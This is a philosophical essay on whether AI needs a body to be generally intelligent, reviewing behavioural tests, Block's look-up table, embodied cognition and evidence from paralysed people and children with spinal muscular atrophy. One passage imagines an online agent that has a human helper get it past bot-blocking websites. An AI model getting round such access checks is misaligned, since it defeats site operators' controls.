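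One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* compared praise for AI to firing a cannonball, measuring its speed and path against a bird's, and announcing that people had achieved flight. The comparison is fair if the machine only superficially resembles an intelligent one. We can test a cannonball's resemblance to a bird by checking whether it can turn, stay up and land gently. A critic of AI can similarly name, before the test, the tasks a system should fail if it lacks the feature the critic thinks is missing.

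In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages usually follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. Then a bear attacks one islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks, and the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text will fail when a good answer depends on circumstances it cannot observe.

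Chatbots can now give sensible advice about bears, but they have read a great deal about them, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. A fairer test would involve something that nobody has described in writing. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter proposed such a case on his blog. He argued that language models decide legal cases like law students, because judges sometimes leave their political or economic reasons out of their written opinions. A commenter asked whether this showed a lack of intelligence or only a lack of information. A clever person who had read only the published opinions might make the same mistakes, so a test of intelligence would need to give people and machines the same information.

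### The argument from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that the best language models already have general intelligence, even though they have no bodies. They start from the common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each), but not perfection, because no human is perfect. They also argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by conversation and problem solving, without examining their inner workings.

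Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in an article for their university. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text messages. In a study from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier, expert performance, includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues wrote that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers.

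Chen and colleagues use three examples to reject the objection that general intelligence needs a body. People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and would say the same of a living brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, but his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence and that critics who demand a body have a human-centred bias.

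The alien example is about what "intelligent" means. If most people would call the alien intelligent, then having a body is not part of what they mean by the word. But this doesn't show that such an alien could exist, just as agreeing that a hovering pig would be flying doesn't show that pigs can hover.

A brain in a vat that surgeons took from an adult would have had a body while it was learning to think, and nobody knows whether a brain grown in the vat would learn to think at all. Hawking is the only real case of the three. He had an ordinary childhood before he fell ill at about 21, and he could still see and hear afterwards. His life is good evidence that an adult can do physics with very little movement, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop without a body.

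In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner argues that these examples miss the main reason for requiring a body. As he understands it, people think a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. This requirement is more plausible but much easier to meet. A program that writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes responds to feedback without arms or legs.

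### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. Commenting on both blogs, he points out that a large enough look-up table could handle any task set and answered through a keyboard. He says the people who programmed the table would be intelligent, but no one would call the table itself intelligent.

Ned Block set out this argument in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a huge team of programmers writing down a sensible reply to everything a judge might say at every point in an hour-long conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far on this list and sends the next reply. It would pass a Turing test of that length, although it only matches strings of letters. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

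Nobody could build such a machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates the size of a table for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each extra word multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10,000, so the table needs 10<sup>400</sup> entries, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) uses the same rapid growth to argue that the human mind cannot be a look-up table.

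Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because he is making a conceptual point. He is right that the table shows intelligence to be more than correct output. But behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence, and how good it is depends on what could realistically have produced it. A physical machine that handles long, unpredictable conversations cannot be looking up whole replies, so it must be using patterns that let it produce a vast number of answers from much less stored information. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

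Language models memorise some of their training text, which raises the question of how much they resemble the look-up table. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, contrasts retrieving stored answers, as the table does, with processing the question flexibly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reviews tests designed so that models could not have seen the answers before, and concludes that the look-up table view is highly implausible in the cases it discusses.

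Some networks move from memorising to a general method as they learn. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes one that learned modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then learned a general method for calculating them, and finally removed the parts that stored the memorised sums.

Block's argument doesn't show that intelligence needs a body or living cells. A robot could look up every movement in a table of sensor readings, and having arms and legs would not make it any more intelligent. The table has no way to deal with a situation that its programmers did not list. We might not even need to look inside the machine to discover this. In a reply to Block called *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks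 intelligence. One obvious sign would be that Block's machine has no reply once the hour is up.

Maudlin's better argument is that we should consider where behaviour comes from. A quick look is usually enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if many people have been making convincing fakes. Engineers trained language models on human writing, so humanlike conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This is a good reason to rely less on the Turing test and more on problems whose solutions nobody has written down.

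### Do the critics have a better definition?

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, accuses Chen and colleagues of changing their definition partway through, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but then call it bias to include tasks that involve moving. Story is right that their definition is human-centred. Whether general intelligence requires a body then depends on which tasks they count as cognitive, which they must decide before running any test. If tying a shoelace is a cognitive task, at least that part of general intelligence requires a body by definition, since a system without hands cannot do it. If it isn't, failing to tie one doesn't count against the system.

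Chen and colleagues leave out physical skills because people can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, yet nobody thinks this makes people less intelligent. This is sensible, but it limits their conclusion to non-physical tasks. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about their article, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

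The psychologist Gary Marcus, with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that artificial general intelligence originally meant robust, flexible ability across many environments, and that high benchmark scores fall short of this. They also argue that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In one study they cite, people and language models often reached the same verdict on how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

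The news study shows that agreement on easy cases can hide a real difference in judgement. Behaviour can still be useful evidence, because overconfidence is itself behaviour, and the researchers found it by comparing answers in harder cases. Marcus and his co-authors made a weaker argument when they played down AI solutions to open problems in mathematics as mainly recombining existing techniques. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous problems in the field.

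The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the whole approach in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He says that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if "cognitive" just means requiring intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal is too broad to separate it from pyrite. He says skill in mathematics or language follows from intelligence but is not its essence, which he takes to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

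Listing the tasks without using the word "cognitive" easily answers the charge of circularity. The comparison with gold is more useful because it shows that the critics need to provide a test. Chemists can distinguish gold from pyrite with tests that do not depend on colour. Feser's definition would provide an equivalent test if he said what a system must do to show that it forms concepts and reasons with them. But he treats computers' lack of intelligence as a conceptual point about how they work, which no performance could overturn. He takes a program's revealing mistakes as a sign that it doesn't understand, and when engineers fix them, he says they have only made the simulation more convincing.

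Feser compares AI to stage magicians, who can produce only the appearance of magic. But a machine that produces a valid proof has produced a real one, while a magician who seems to saw someone in half hasn't done it. Feser can still argue that the machine doesn't understand its proof, relying on John Searle's claim that computers process symbols without grasping their meaning. That argument is about whether the machine has a mind, and it doesn't show that the machine can't solve unfamiliar problems.

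Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that the comparison between people and machines is unequal. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but we know that engineers built language models to predict text, and he thinks this is enough to explain what they do. He would accept a machine as generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This standard is too strict. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human thought by the activity of neurons. Knowing that engineers train models to predict text also doesn't tell us what methods the models learn for doing so. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise rejects the view that text prediction or the lack of a body proves that a model has no access to meaning. It argues that current models have substantial understanding in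 limited areas, but not humanlike understanding based on experience.

### Stating the criteria first

In July 2026, Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, tried to set out in advance what would count as a requirement for general intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. A proposed requirement must meet four criteria. Any general intelligence must need it, not just the human kind. It must not be part of another requirement on the list. It must operate at its own level of description, such as the computational or the institutional. And at least two independent fields of research must support it. He began with thirty candidates and ended with twenty-three, including embodiment, emotion, causal reasoning and the grounding of symbols in the things they stand for.

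Necessity is the right criterion, but it is hard to apply. According to Bakshi, a feature is necessary if a system without it would fail across some significant class of domains. Applying this test requires knowing how systems without the feature perform, which is what we were trying to find out. Support from several fields doesn't solve the problem if it all comes from one species. Bakshi's case for embodiment draws on psychology, neurology, and legal concepts such as assault, which depend on a person having a body, but all of these are about humans.

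Bakshi admits that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the more moderate claim that a body provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. Even if that is true, general intelligence may not need those structures, and a body may not be their only source. Bakshi himself says that a system could ground its symbols through non-biological sensors. He also admits that his case for needing grounding and causal reasoning is stronger than his case for needing embodiment or social intelligence. By his own first criterion, embodiment should have remained a candidate.

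He does make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. His main thesis is that progress on one requirement won't automatically bring progress on the others. His example is the ARC puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5% on them in December 2024, but similar models later scored roughly 20% or less on the harder second version. Newer results weaken that example. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version under standard conditions and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between moves.

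Bakshi also predicts that no single advance in design will bring similar gains in physical tasks, such as controlling a robot arm, and in formal reasoning, such as mathematics. One model could prove him wrong by improving on both kinds of test by amounts within a factor of two of each other, without special training for either. If he is right, and models keep getting better at mathematics without getting much better at controlling robots, that dissociation would suggest that mathematical reasoning does not need physical skill.

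## Why might intelligence need a body?

Most arguments that intelligence needs a body come from embodied cognition, a research programme in philosophy, psychology and robotics. Its supporters agree that older theories of the mind neglected the body, but they disagree about what the body contributes. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro sorts their claims into three theses, which also structure the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Embodied Cognition*. The conceptualization thesis is that an animal's body shapes and limits the concepts it can acquire. The replacement thesis is that interaction between a body and its surroundings explains what scientists had attributed to symbols and models inside the head. The constitution thesis is that the body is literally part of the mind. Someone can accept one thesis and reject the others, and the three have very different consequences for a system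 without a body.

### Concepts that come from having a body

The best-known case for the conceptualization thesis comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They start by noting that people often understand unfamiliar things through metaphor. A parent might explain an election to a child as a foot race, in which the candidates pace themselves, get tired and sometimes trip each other up. This works only if the child already understands races. Not every concept can be explained through another, so people must acquire some basic concepts without metaphor.

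Lakoff and Johnson think that basic concepts such as "up" and "front" come from moving a human body around. In their view, we have the concept "up" because we stand upright, and almost every movement we make changes our upright position, keeps it or takes it into account. They explain "front", "back", "pushing" and "pulling" similarly. We then use these bodily concepts as metaphors for abstract things, as when we say that prices rise or that someone is feeling down. They infer that intelligent spheres, which would have no top or front, could not develop some of our concepts.

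The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou ties concepts to the body differently, holding that thinking about a lake partly reactivates the brain systems we used when we saw, heard and swam in lakes. In *Grounded Cognition*, Barsalou (2026) describes thought as the product of attention, memory and language working together with the senses, the body and its surroundings. Critics reply that an idea can accompany a concept without being part of its meaning. "Bachelor" means an unmarried man, even if the word makes us picture a young man in an untidy flat. Similarly, "kick" may make us think of moving a leg without that movement being part of the word's meaning. It is also hard to say which sights or movements could make up the concept of justice.

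Even if Lakoff and Johnson are right that we build abstract concepts from bodily experience through metaphor, this implies only that a bodiless system would think differently from us. It might build its metaphors from copying, deleting and waiting for messages instead. To show that such a system couldn't be intelligent, they would need to show that only a body can provide a starting point for, say, algebra. Their example of an intelligent sphere is hypothetical, so people who have never walked or seen provide better evidence of how thought depends on bodily experience.

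### How do people know what is relevant?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s and set out his objections in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His most influential argument is about the frame problem, which Wheeler (2008) defines in *Cognition in Context* as the difficulty of explaining, without appealing to magic, how a system can respond to whatever is relevant in its current situation.

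Suppose a robot at a child's birthday party has to carry the cake to the table, and its memory contains thousands of facts about the room. Carrying the cake also moves the candles but leaves the walls the same colour, so the robot needs some way to update the right facts. Programmers can deal with that, but it is much harder to tell the robot which facts to consider. If the candles are lit, a paper streamer hanging over the robot's path matters, while the colour of the chairs does not. But the colour would matter if the birthday girl had asked for her cake to go in front of the red chair. Almost any fact could be relevant in some circumstances, so nobody can write a complete list of the relevant ones, and checking every fact would take the robot too long.

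In the 1970s Marvin Minsky proposed giving programs "frames", which are stored outlines of typical situations. A birthday-party frame would list a cake, candles and presents. To use it, a robot would first have to recognise that it was at a party and not in a bakery, which also has cakes. It would need another frame to know which features of the room to look at. Dreyfus argued that this regress has no end. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* makes the point that there is no "frame of all frames".

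Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because they never start with a list of neutral facts. He drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that consciousness is inseparable from the body. Merleau-Ponty observed that someone looking at a painting steps back or forward to where it looks best, guided by a feeling of being too close or too far away rather than by a rule. On Dreyfus's account, a parent carrying the cake steers around the streamer in much the same way. Years of moving around crowded rooms have changed how such rooms look to her, so the streamer stands out as something to avoid and she never considers the chairs.

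This is a strong argument against programs that rely on explicit facts and rules. But a system can also learn what is relevant from many examples, which doesn't require a rule for choosing rules. In "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain" (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that neural networks do not need rules, but argued that a network would have to share our needs, emotions and kind of body to generalise from its experience as we do. That is a claim about human-like intelligence, and a network with a different sense of relevance might be excellent at chemistry even if it were very bad at socialising.

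### Robots that use the world as a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to show that a machine could act sensibly with very little internal processing. Earlier robots had worked more in the way Newell and Simon's theory suggests. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, took a picture of the room, turned it into a symbolic description, worked out a plan and moved. Some tasks took it days, and researchers had to arrange the room carefully so that it could interpret the pictures.

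Brooks's robot Allen had no such description. Its sensors connected directly to three mechanisms, which ran at the same time and competed for control. "Wander" sent the robot in a random direction. "Explore" steered it towards a chosen place and could suppress Wander to keep it on course. "Avoid" stopped and turned the robot whenever something was in its way. If someone moved a chair, Allen sensed it in its new position and had no map to correct. Brooks described this as using "the world as its own model". His robots could find their way around cluttered rooms, and one collected empty soda cans.

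Brooks also argued from evolution for starting with bodies. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could see, move and survive in a changing world, but only a few million more to get from apes to people who could write and do mathematics. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and act. But engineers have succeeded in roughly the opposite order. Computers could beat almost everyone at chess while robots still had trouble picking up unfamiliar objects, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. How long a skill took to evolve is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, or to which skills have to come first.

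Critics doubt that Allen did without internal representations, since its mechanisms sent each other signals that amounted to "go ahead" and "stop". They also doubt that the approach extends to more advanced thinking. The philosopher Mohan Matthen imagines an animal that has learned the way from A to B and from A to C. If it can then work out how to go directly from B to C, it must be using some internal record of how the three places are related. People can also think about unicorns, or about what would happen if they sawed through a tree from the other side, and the world can't be its own model of things that don't exist or haven't happened. Brooks's position later became more moderate. His *New Approaches to Robotics* describes robots that use representations, plans and goals, though not in the traditional way.

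If the replacement thesis were true of all thinking, a system without a body would struggle, because it would have no physical surroundings to rely on. But many of the tasks we might give it, such as planning a journey or finding a flaw in a proof, are about things that are not in front of anyone. A system can also use its surroundings as a model without a robot's body. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni proposed building agents that work in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases. Such an agent can check whether a file exists instead of relying on memory, much as Allen checked for chairs.

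### When the body does the computing

A well-built body can make some calculations unnecessary. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990), for example, describes a two-legged machine that walks downhill with only gravity and momentum driving its legs. The legs are stiff, hinged at the hip, and end in curved feet. The standing leg rolls forward over its foot like a section of a wheel, while the free leg swings forward like a pendulum and lands in time to take the machine's weight. Small motors fold up the swinging foot so that it doesn't catch on the ground, but they don't drive the walk. The machine loses some energy at each landing and regains it by walking downhill. On a 2.5% slope it walks at 0.46 metres per second.

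The machine also recovers from small disturbances, although no part of it measures them. McGeer calculated that, on that slope, an error in its speed shrinks to about 70% of its size with each step, so about 17% remains after five steps (0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.17).

Honda's humanoid robot Asimo walked in a very different way, with a computer that constantly monitored and adjusted the angle of every joint. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004), in *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, compared it with three robots that they had developed from passive walkers by adding small motors, so that the robots could walk on level ground. They measured efficiency by the cost of transport:

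$$c = \frac{\text{energy used}}{\text{weight} \times \text{distance travelled}}$$

Cornell University's robot weighs about 125 newtons. Each second it uses 11 joules and travels 0.44 metres, so it uses 11 / (125 × 0.44), or 0.2, joules per newton of weight for each metre travelled, about the same as a person. Collins and colleagues estimated that Asimo uses 3.2, sixteen times as much, though Scientific American put the difference at about ten times. The Cornell robot also needs very little control. Its program has 68 lines of code and uses only about 10 bits of sensor information per step.

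The philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested in 1995 that minds might work like the governor on a steam engine, in which two balls spin on a spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. The governor's parts influence each other continuously, so it controls the speed without calculating the difference between the actual speed and the desired one. Researchers have since used the mathematics of such systems to describe how people wag two fingers in time and how babies make stepping movements. Critics object that these movements are hardly examples of thinking.

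Perception is a better example. Infinitely many arrangements of surfaces could produce the same still image on the retina. The psychologist James Gibson pointed out that animals don't have to guess among them from one image, because they can move. As someone walks around a table, the image of its top changes in a way that only a table of that shape would produce.

In all these cases, the body reduces the computing a task requires. This is useful but doesn't make a body necessary, since Asimo could walk without such savings, and a system without legs doesn't have to walk at all. Intelligence would need a body in practice if the body saved more computing than any practical computer could make up for, but nobody has shown this for reasoning.

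### Is the body a cause of thinking or a part of it?

Supporters of the constitution thesis think that the body is part of thinking and not just a cause of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison, the body is like the baking powder in a scone rather than the hot oven that bakes it. Supporters usually argue that the brain, the body and the surroundings are coupled, meaning that they continuously affect one another, so we can't describe how one behaves without referring to the others.

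The philosopher Andy Clark extends this argument to tools. A writer often scribbles something, reads it, and has a new thought because of what she reads, so Clark counts the paper as part of the system that does the thinking. In 1998, he and David Chalmers compared two people going to a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his memory.

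In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of concluding that something is part of a thinking process because it is connected to one. The nerves connected to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa aim their argument mainly at tools, but it also applies to bodies, since a racing heart can change what someone thinks without being part of the thought.

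They also say that we need a "mark of the cognitive", a way to tell thinking from other processes. They propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed to use those marks that way, whereas his thought about the street doesn't depend on agreement. They admit that psychologists have no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

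Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to the two sides misunderstanding each other. Defenders of the constitution thesis don't count every cause of thinking as part of it. The words a pencil leaves on the page contribute to the next sentence, but its scratching sound doesn't. Defenders also don't claim that the pencil thinks. A single neuron can be part of a brain that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 without thinking so itself.

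This answers the joke, but it doesn't show that feedback is enough to make a thing part of the person using it. Each cut in a tree affects how a woodcutter aims the next blow, and we don't usually say that the axe is part of her. The philosopher Robert Rupert, who makes this comparison, thinks we can explain everything about Otto by saying that he uses a notebook. Taking the notebook away to see what happens wouldn't help, for the same reason that it wouldn't help to take away the paper people use to solve DONALD + GERALD.

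The dispute has little bearing on whether other systems need bodies. Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto relies on functionalism, since his notebook counts as memory only because of what it does. By the same reasoning, anything that did the body's job would be as good as a body. So even if our bodies are part of our minds, another kind of mind could have different parts. Shapiro also points out that this functionalist reasoning fits badly with other commitments of embodied cognition.

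### How symbols get their meaning

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave a different reason to connect a thinking machine to the world. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't understand, so she could look up symbols forever without finding out what any of them means. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. People can read its output as a statement about horses, but the connection with horses exists only in their minds.

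Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols directly to the things they name. Suppose a machine with a camera has learned to pick out horses and to recognise stripes. If someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise the first zebra it sees. It has grounded the new word by combining two words it had already grounded through perception. He thought a fully grounded system would need a robot's ability to sense, sort and handle the things its symbols are about.

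But a fixed camera would be enough in the zebra example, even though it lacks the skilled body that Dreyfus described. So intelligence may need grounding but not a body.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend the claim in their title, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define grounding as a consistent, causal connection between symbols and things outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. Computers take up space too, but the paper doesn't count this as embodiment, because a program gives the same results on any suitable hardware. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four properties (motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience) and ask what each one requires.

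An agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others. Ma and Narayanan argue that symbols have no such ranking in themselves, so it has to come from a connection to something outside them, called grounding. They see survival as one very difficult, long-lasting goal, and suggest that a digital agent could have a different one. They think language models predict text extremely well without any grounding. To learn about causes, an agent has to act and see what changes, but it can do this in any environment with consistent rules. To learn from experience, it needs feedback about what is better or worse and a way to use that feedback. Programs without bodies have taught themselves chess and Go this way. Ma and Narayanan conclude that all four properties except prediction need grounding, and that none needs a body.

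To illustrate this, they imagine a language model that works on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares how much each brings in, and expands the most profitable lines. A human helper transfers money and gets the model past websites that block bots, but does only what the model tells them to.

Ma and Narayanan's four-part definition supports their claim that intelligence doesn't need a body better than their claim that it needs grounding. They examine five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and argue that anything with all four properties would satisfy every one. If that is right, a single bodiless agent with all four properties would prove that intelligence doesn't need a body. It wouldn't prove that intelligence needs grounding, because another agent might satisfy the definitions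 without it. Ma and Narayanan reply that prediction alone satisfies none of the definitions, but that excludes only systems that can do nothing except predict.

A system can also have these properties without being generally intelligent. A program that teaches itself Go has a goal, predicts what will follow from its moves, learns which moves lead to a win and improves with experience. But it can only play Go, so it doesn't meet Legg and Hutter's requirement that an agent succeed in a wide range of environments. The definition needs to specify how broad each ability has to be. The imaginary internet agent has this breadth, but it has a helper with hands, and it learned its language from people with bodies.

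"Grounding" is defined just as loosely. If winning at Go is enough to ground a program, almost any program that receives a score is grounded, and the requirement excludes very little. Elsewhere Ma and Narayanan set a stricter standard, that rewards must be connected to usefulness in the real world. A score in a game doesn't solve Harnad's problem, which was how words get their meaning.

Ma and Narayanan make two large concessions. They accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects fall and slide. They say intelligence doesn't require this intuition, which is reasonable for work like mathematics but not for work like plumbing. They also expect artificial intelligence to appear first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. That expectation is doubtful given what language models can already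 do.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report based on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, though it may not be enough on its own. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. They also argue that an agent that explores its surroundings and is changed by them gets the experience it needs to understand them and to adapt when they change.

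The problem with the first two reasons is that every animal has a body, whether or not its intelligence depends on having one. Fellous and colleagues also describe intelligence broadly, as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, so it needs a body by definition. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind, but they don't say what an actually intelligent system could do that a simulated one couldn't.

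Their argument about exploration is better, but it doesn't require a physical body. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on an environment and keep the same identity over time. A virtual animal that learns to run in a simulated forest is embodied by this definition, while Ma and Narayanan would say that it has no body and that its environment is digital. Both groups could agree that the animal might become intelligent, and that an agent has to act and receive feedback.

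They would still disagree about the agent that earns money online. It senses, acts and receives feedback, but it has no shape or limbs, and nothing like physics constrains how it moves between websites. Fellous and colleagues think bodies matter partly because of such constraints. Physical movement involves delays, for example, so an embodied agent has to predict what will happen before it can sense it. But an online agent also has to wait for replies and plan for prices that may change in the meantime. If it learned to predict and adapt as well as an embodied agent across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, their hypothesis would be wrong.

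## What do people who cannot move or sense normally show?

People paralysed by drugs while awake have remained aware, which is evidence against the idea that thinking depends on movement. In one of the most direct tests, on 10 January 1946, colleagues of the anaesthetist Scott Smith gave him enough curare to paralyse him completely while he was awake, and a machine breathed for him. Curare is a plant poison that stops nerves from activating muscles, and Smith was uneasy about doctors using it on patients without sedation, according to The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*. When the drug wore off, he said that his mind had been clear throughout, and he could describe what people in the room had said and done. His team published the experiment in 1947. Volunteers in later studies, some of which *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes, also stayed aware while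 similar drugs paralysed them, though many felt anxious and one expected to die.

Psychologists used Smith's result against the "motor theory of thought", which holds that thoughts consist of small movements. According to *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, this theory dominated experimental psychology in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In its best-known version, thinking is talking to oneself with movements too slight to make a sound. People usually attribute this version to the behaviourist John B. Watson, but in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?* (1920) he denied ever holding such a simple view and argued that people think with the whole body.

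Small movements accompany thought. Endicott (2024), in *Inner speech and the body error theory*, describes an experiment in which a sensor picked up tiny tongue movements while students did sums in their heads. In another, silently reading the letter P activated people's lips, while T activated their tongues. Smith stayed clear-headed, which suggests that thought can continue without such movements. But Endicott points out that nobody recorded the activity of Smith's speech muscles, which matters because other researchers have found faint electrical activity in the muscles of animals that curare seemed to have paralysed. Endicott also notes that nobody checked whether Smith was talking to himself in his head, which some people never do.

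Because of the first gap, the motor theory could still be right, but only if electrical traces too weak to move a limb can play the role the theory gave to movements. The second gap matters for theories of inner speech, but not for whether Smith could think at all. A bigger limitation is that Smith, like Stephen Hawking, had learned to think while he could still move.

### Children who never move normally

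Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) provides better evidence about learning. In this genetic disease, a shortage of the protein SMN kills the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control muscles but leaves the senses normal. Children with type 1, a severe form, fall ill in their first six months. Without treatment, they never sit unaided, and most die before age two unless they get help breathing. Children with type 2 can sit but not walk.

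Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined the records of 22 children with type 1, aged 3 to 11, none of whom had received the drugs that now treat the disease. The children had taken Raven's matrices, a test in which they choose the missing piece of a pattern from six options. The examiner pointed to each option, and the child signalled yes or no, sometimes with an eyebrow or the eyes. The median score was 120, and nobody scored below the population average of 100. Children who moved less well also tended to speak less well (a correlation of 0.83), but scores on the matrices were almost unrelated to movement (0.02).

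These scores probably overstate how well children with type 1 do on average. The study left out some of the 74 the clinic had seen, including those who were medically unstable, could not signal yes and no, or had incomplete records. It had no control group, and the test covers only reasoning about visual patterns. The examiner who pointed to the options also interpreted the child's signals, so she could have given hints without meaning to. Leaving out children who would have done badly raises the average but not any individual child's score. So unless hints explain the high scores, some children who have never sat up unaided reason better than most children their age.

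*Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes three experiments with toddlers who had type 2 spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) and had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In the first, an experimenter hid a small object under one of several cups on a tray and turned the tray halfway round. Twelve children with SMA did as well at finding the object as healthy children of the same age. In the second, 14 children with SMA did better than 14 healthy children at finding an object that someone had moved out of sight among three hiding places.

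The third experiment tested 12 French-speaking children with SMA and 12 healthy children on words for spatial relations. Both groups understood the words equally well, but the children with SMA were better at using "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest prepositions to learn. A child who can't fetch a toy has to tell someone else where it is, which may give her more practice with such words. She may also watch her surroundings more closely.

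Other studies have had less encouraging results. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a 2019 review of nine studies, found that three reported normal cognition, three above-average cognition in some respects, and three impairment. The even split is hard to interpret because the studies used different tests on different types of SMA. One of the three that found impairment used a scale of everyday independence, on which a child with weak muscles is likely to score badly. Another used an eye tracker to test children with type 1 on matching pairs of pictures, and found that they were slower and less accurate than healthy children. This conflicts with Zappa's result, though using an eye tracker takes practice.

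The largest of the nine studies, by von Gontard and colleagues (2002), tested 96 children and adolescents and found normal intelligence. But 128 of the 261 patients on the researchers' original list had died, most of them with type 1. Some of the 18 survivors classified as type 1 were also borderline and might have belonged in type 2.

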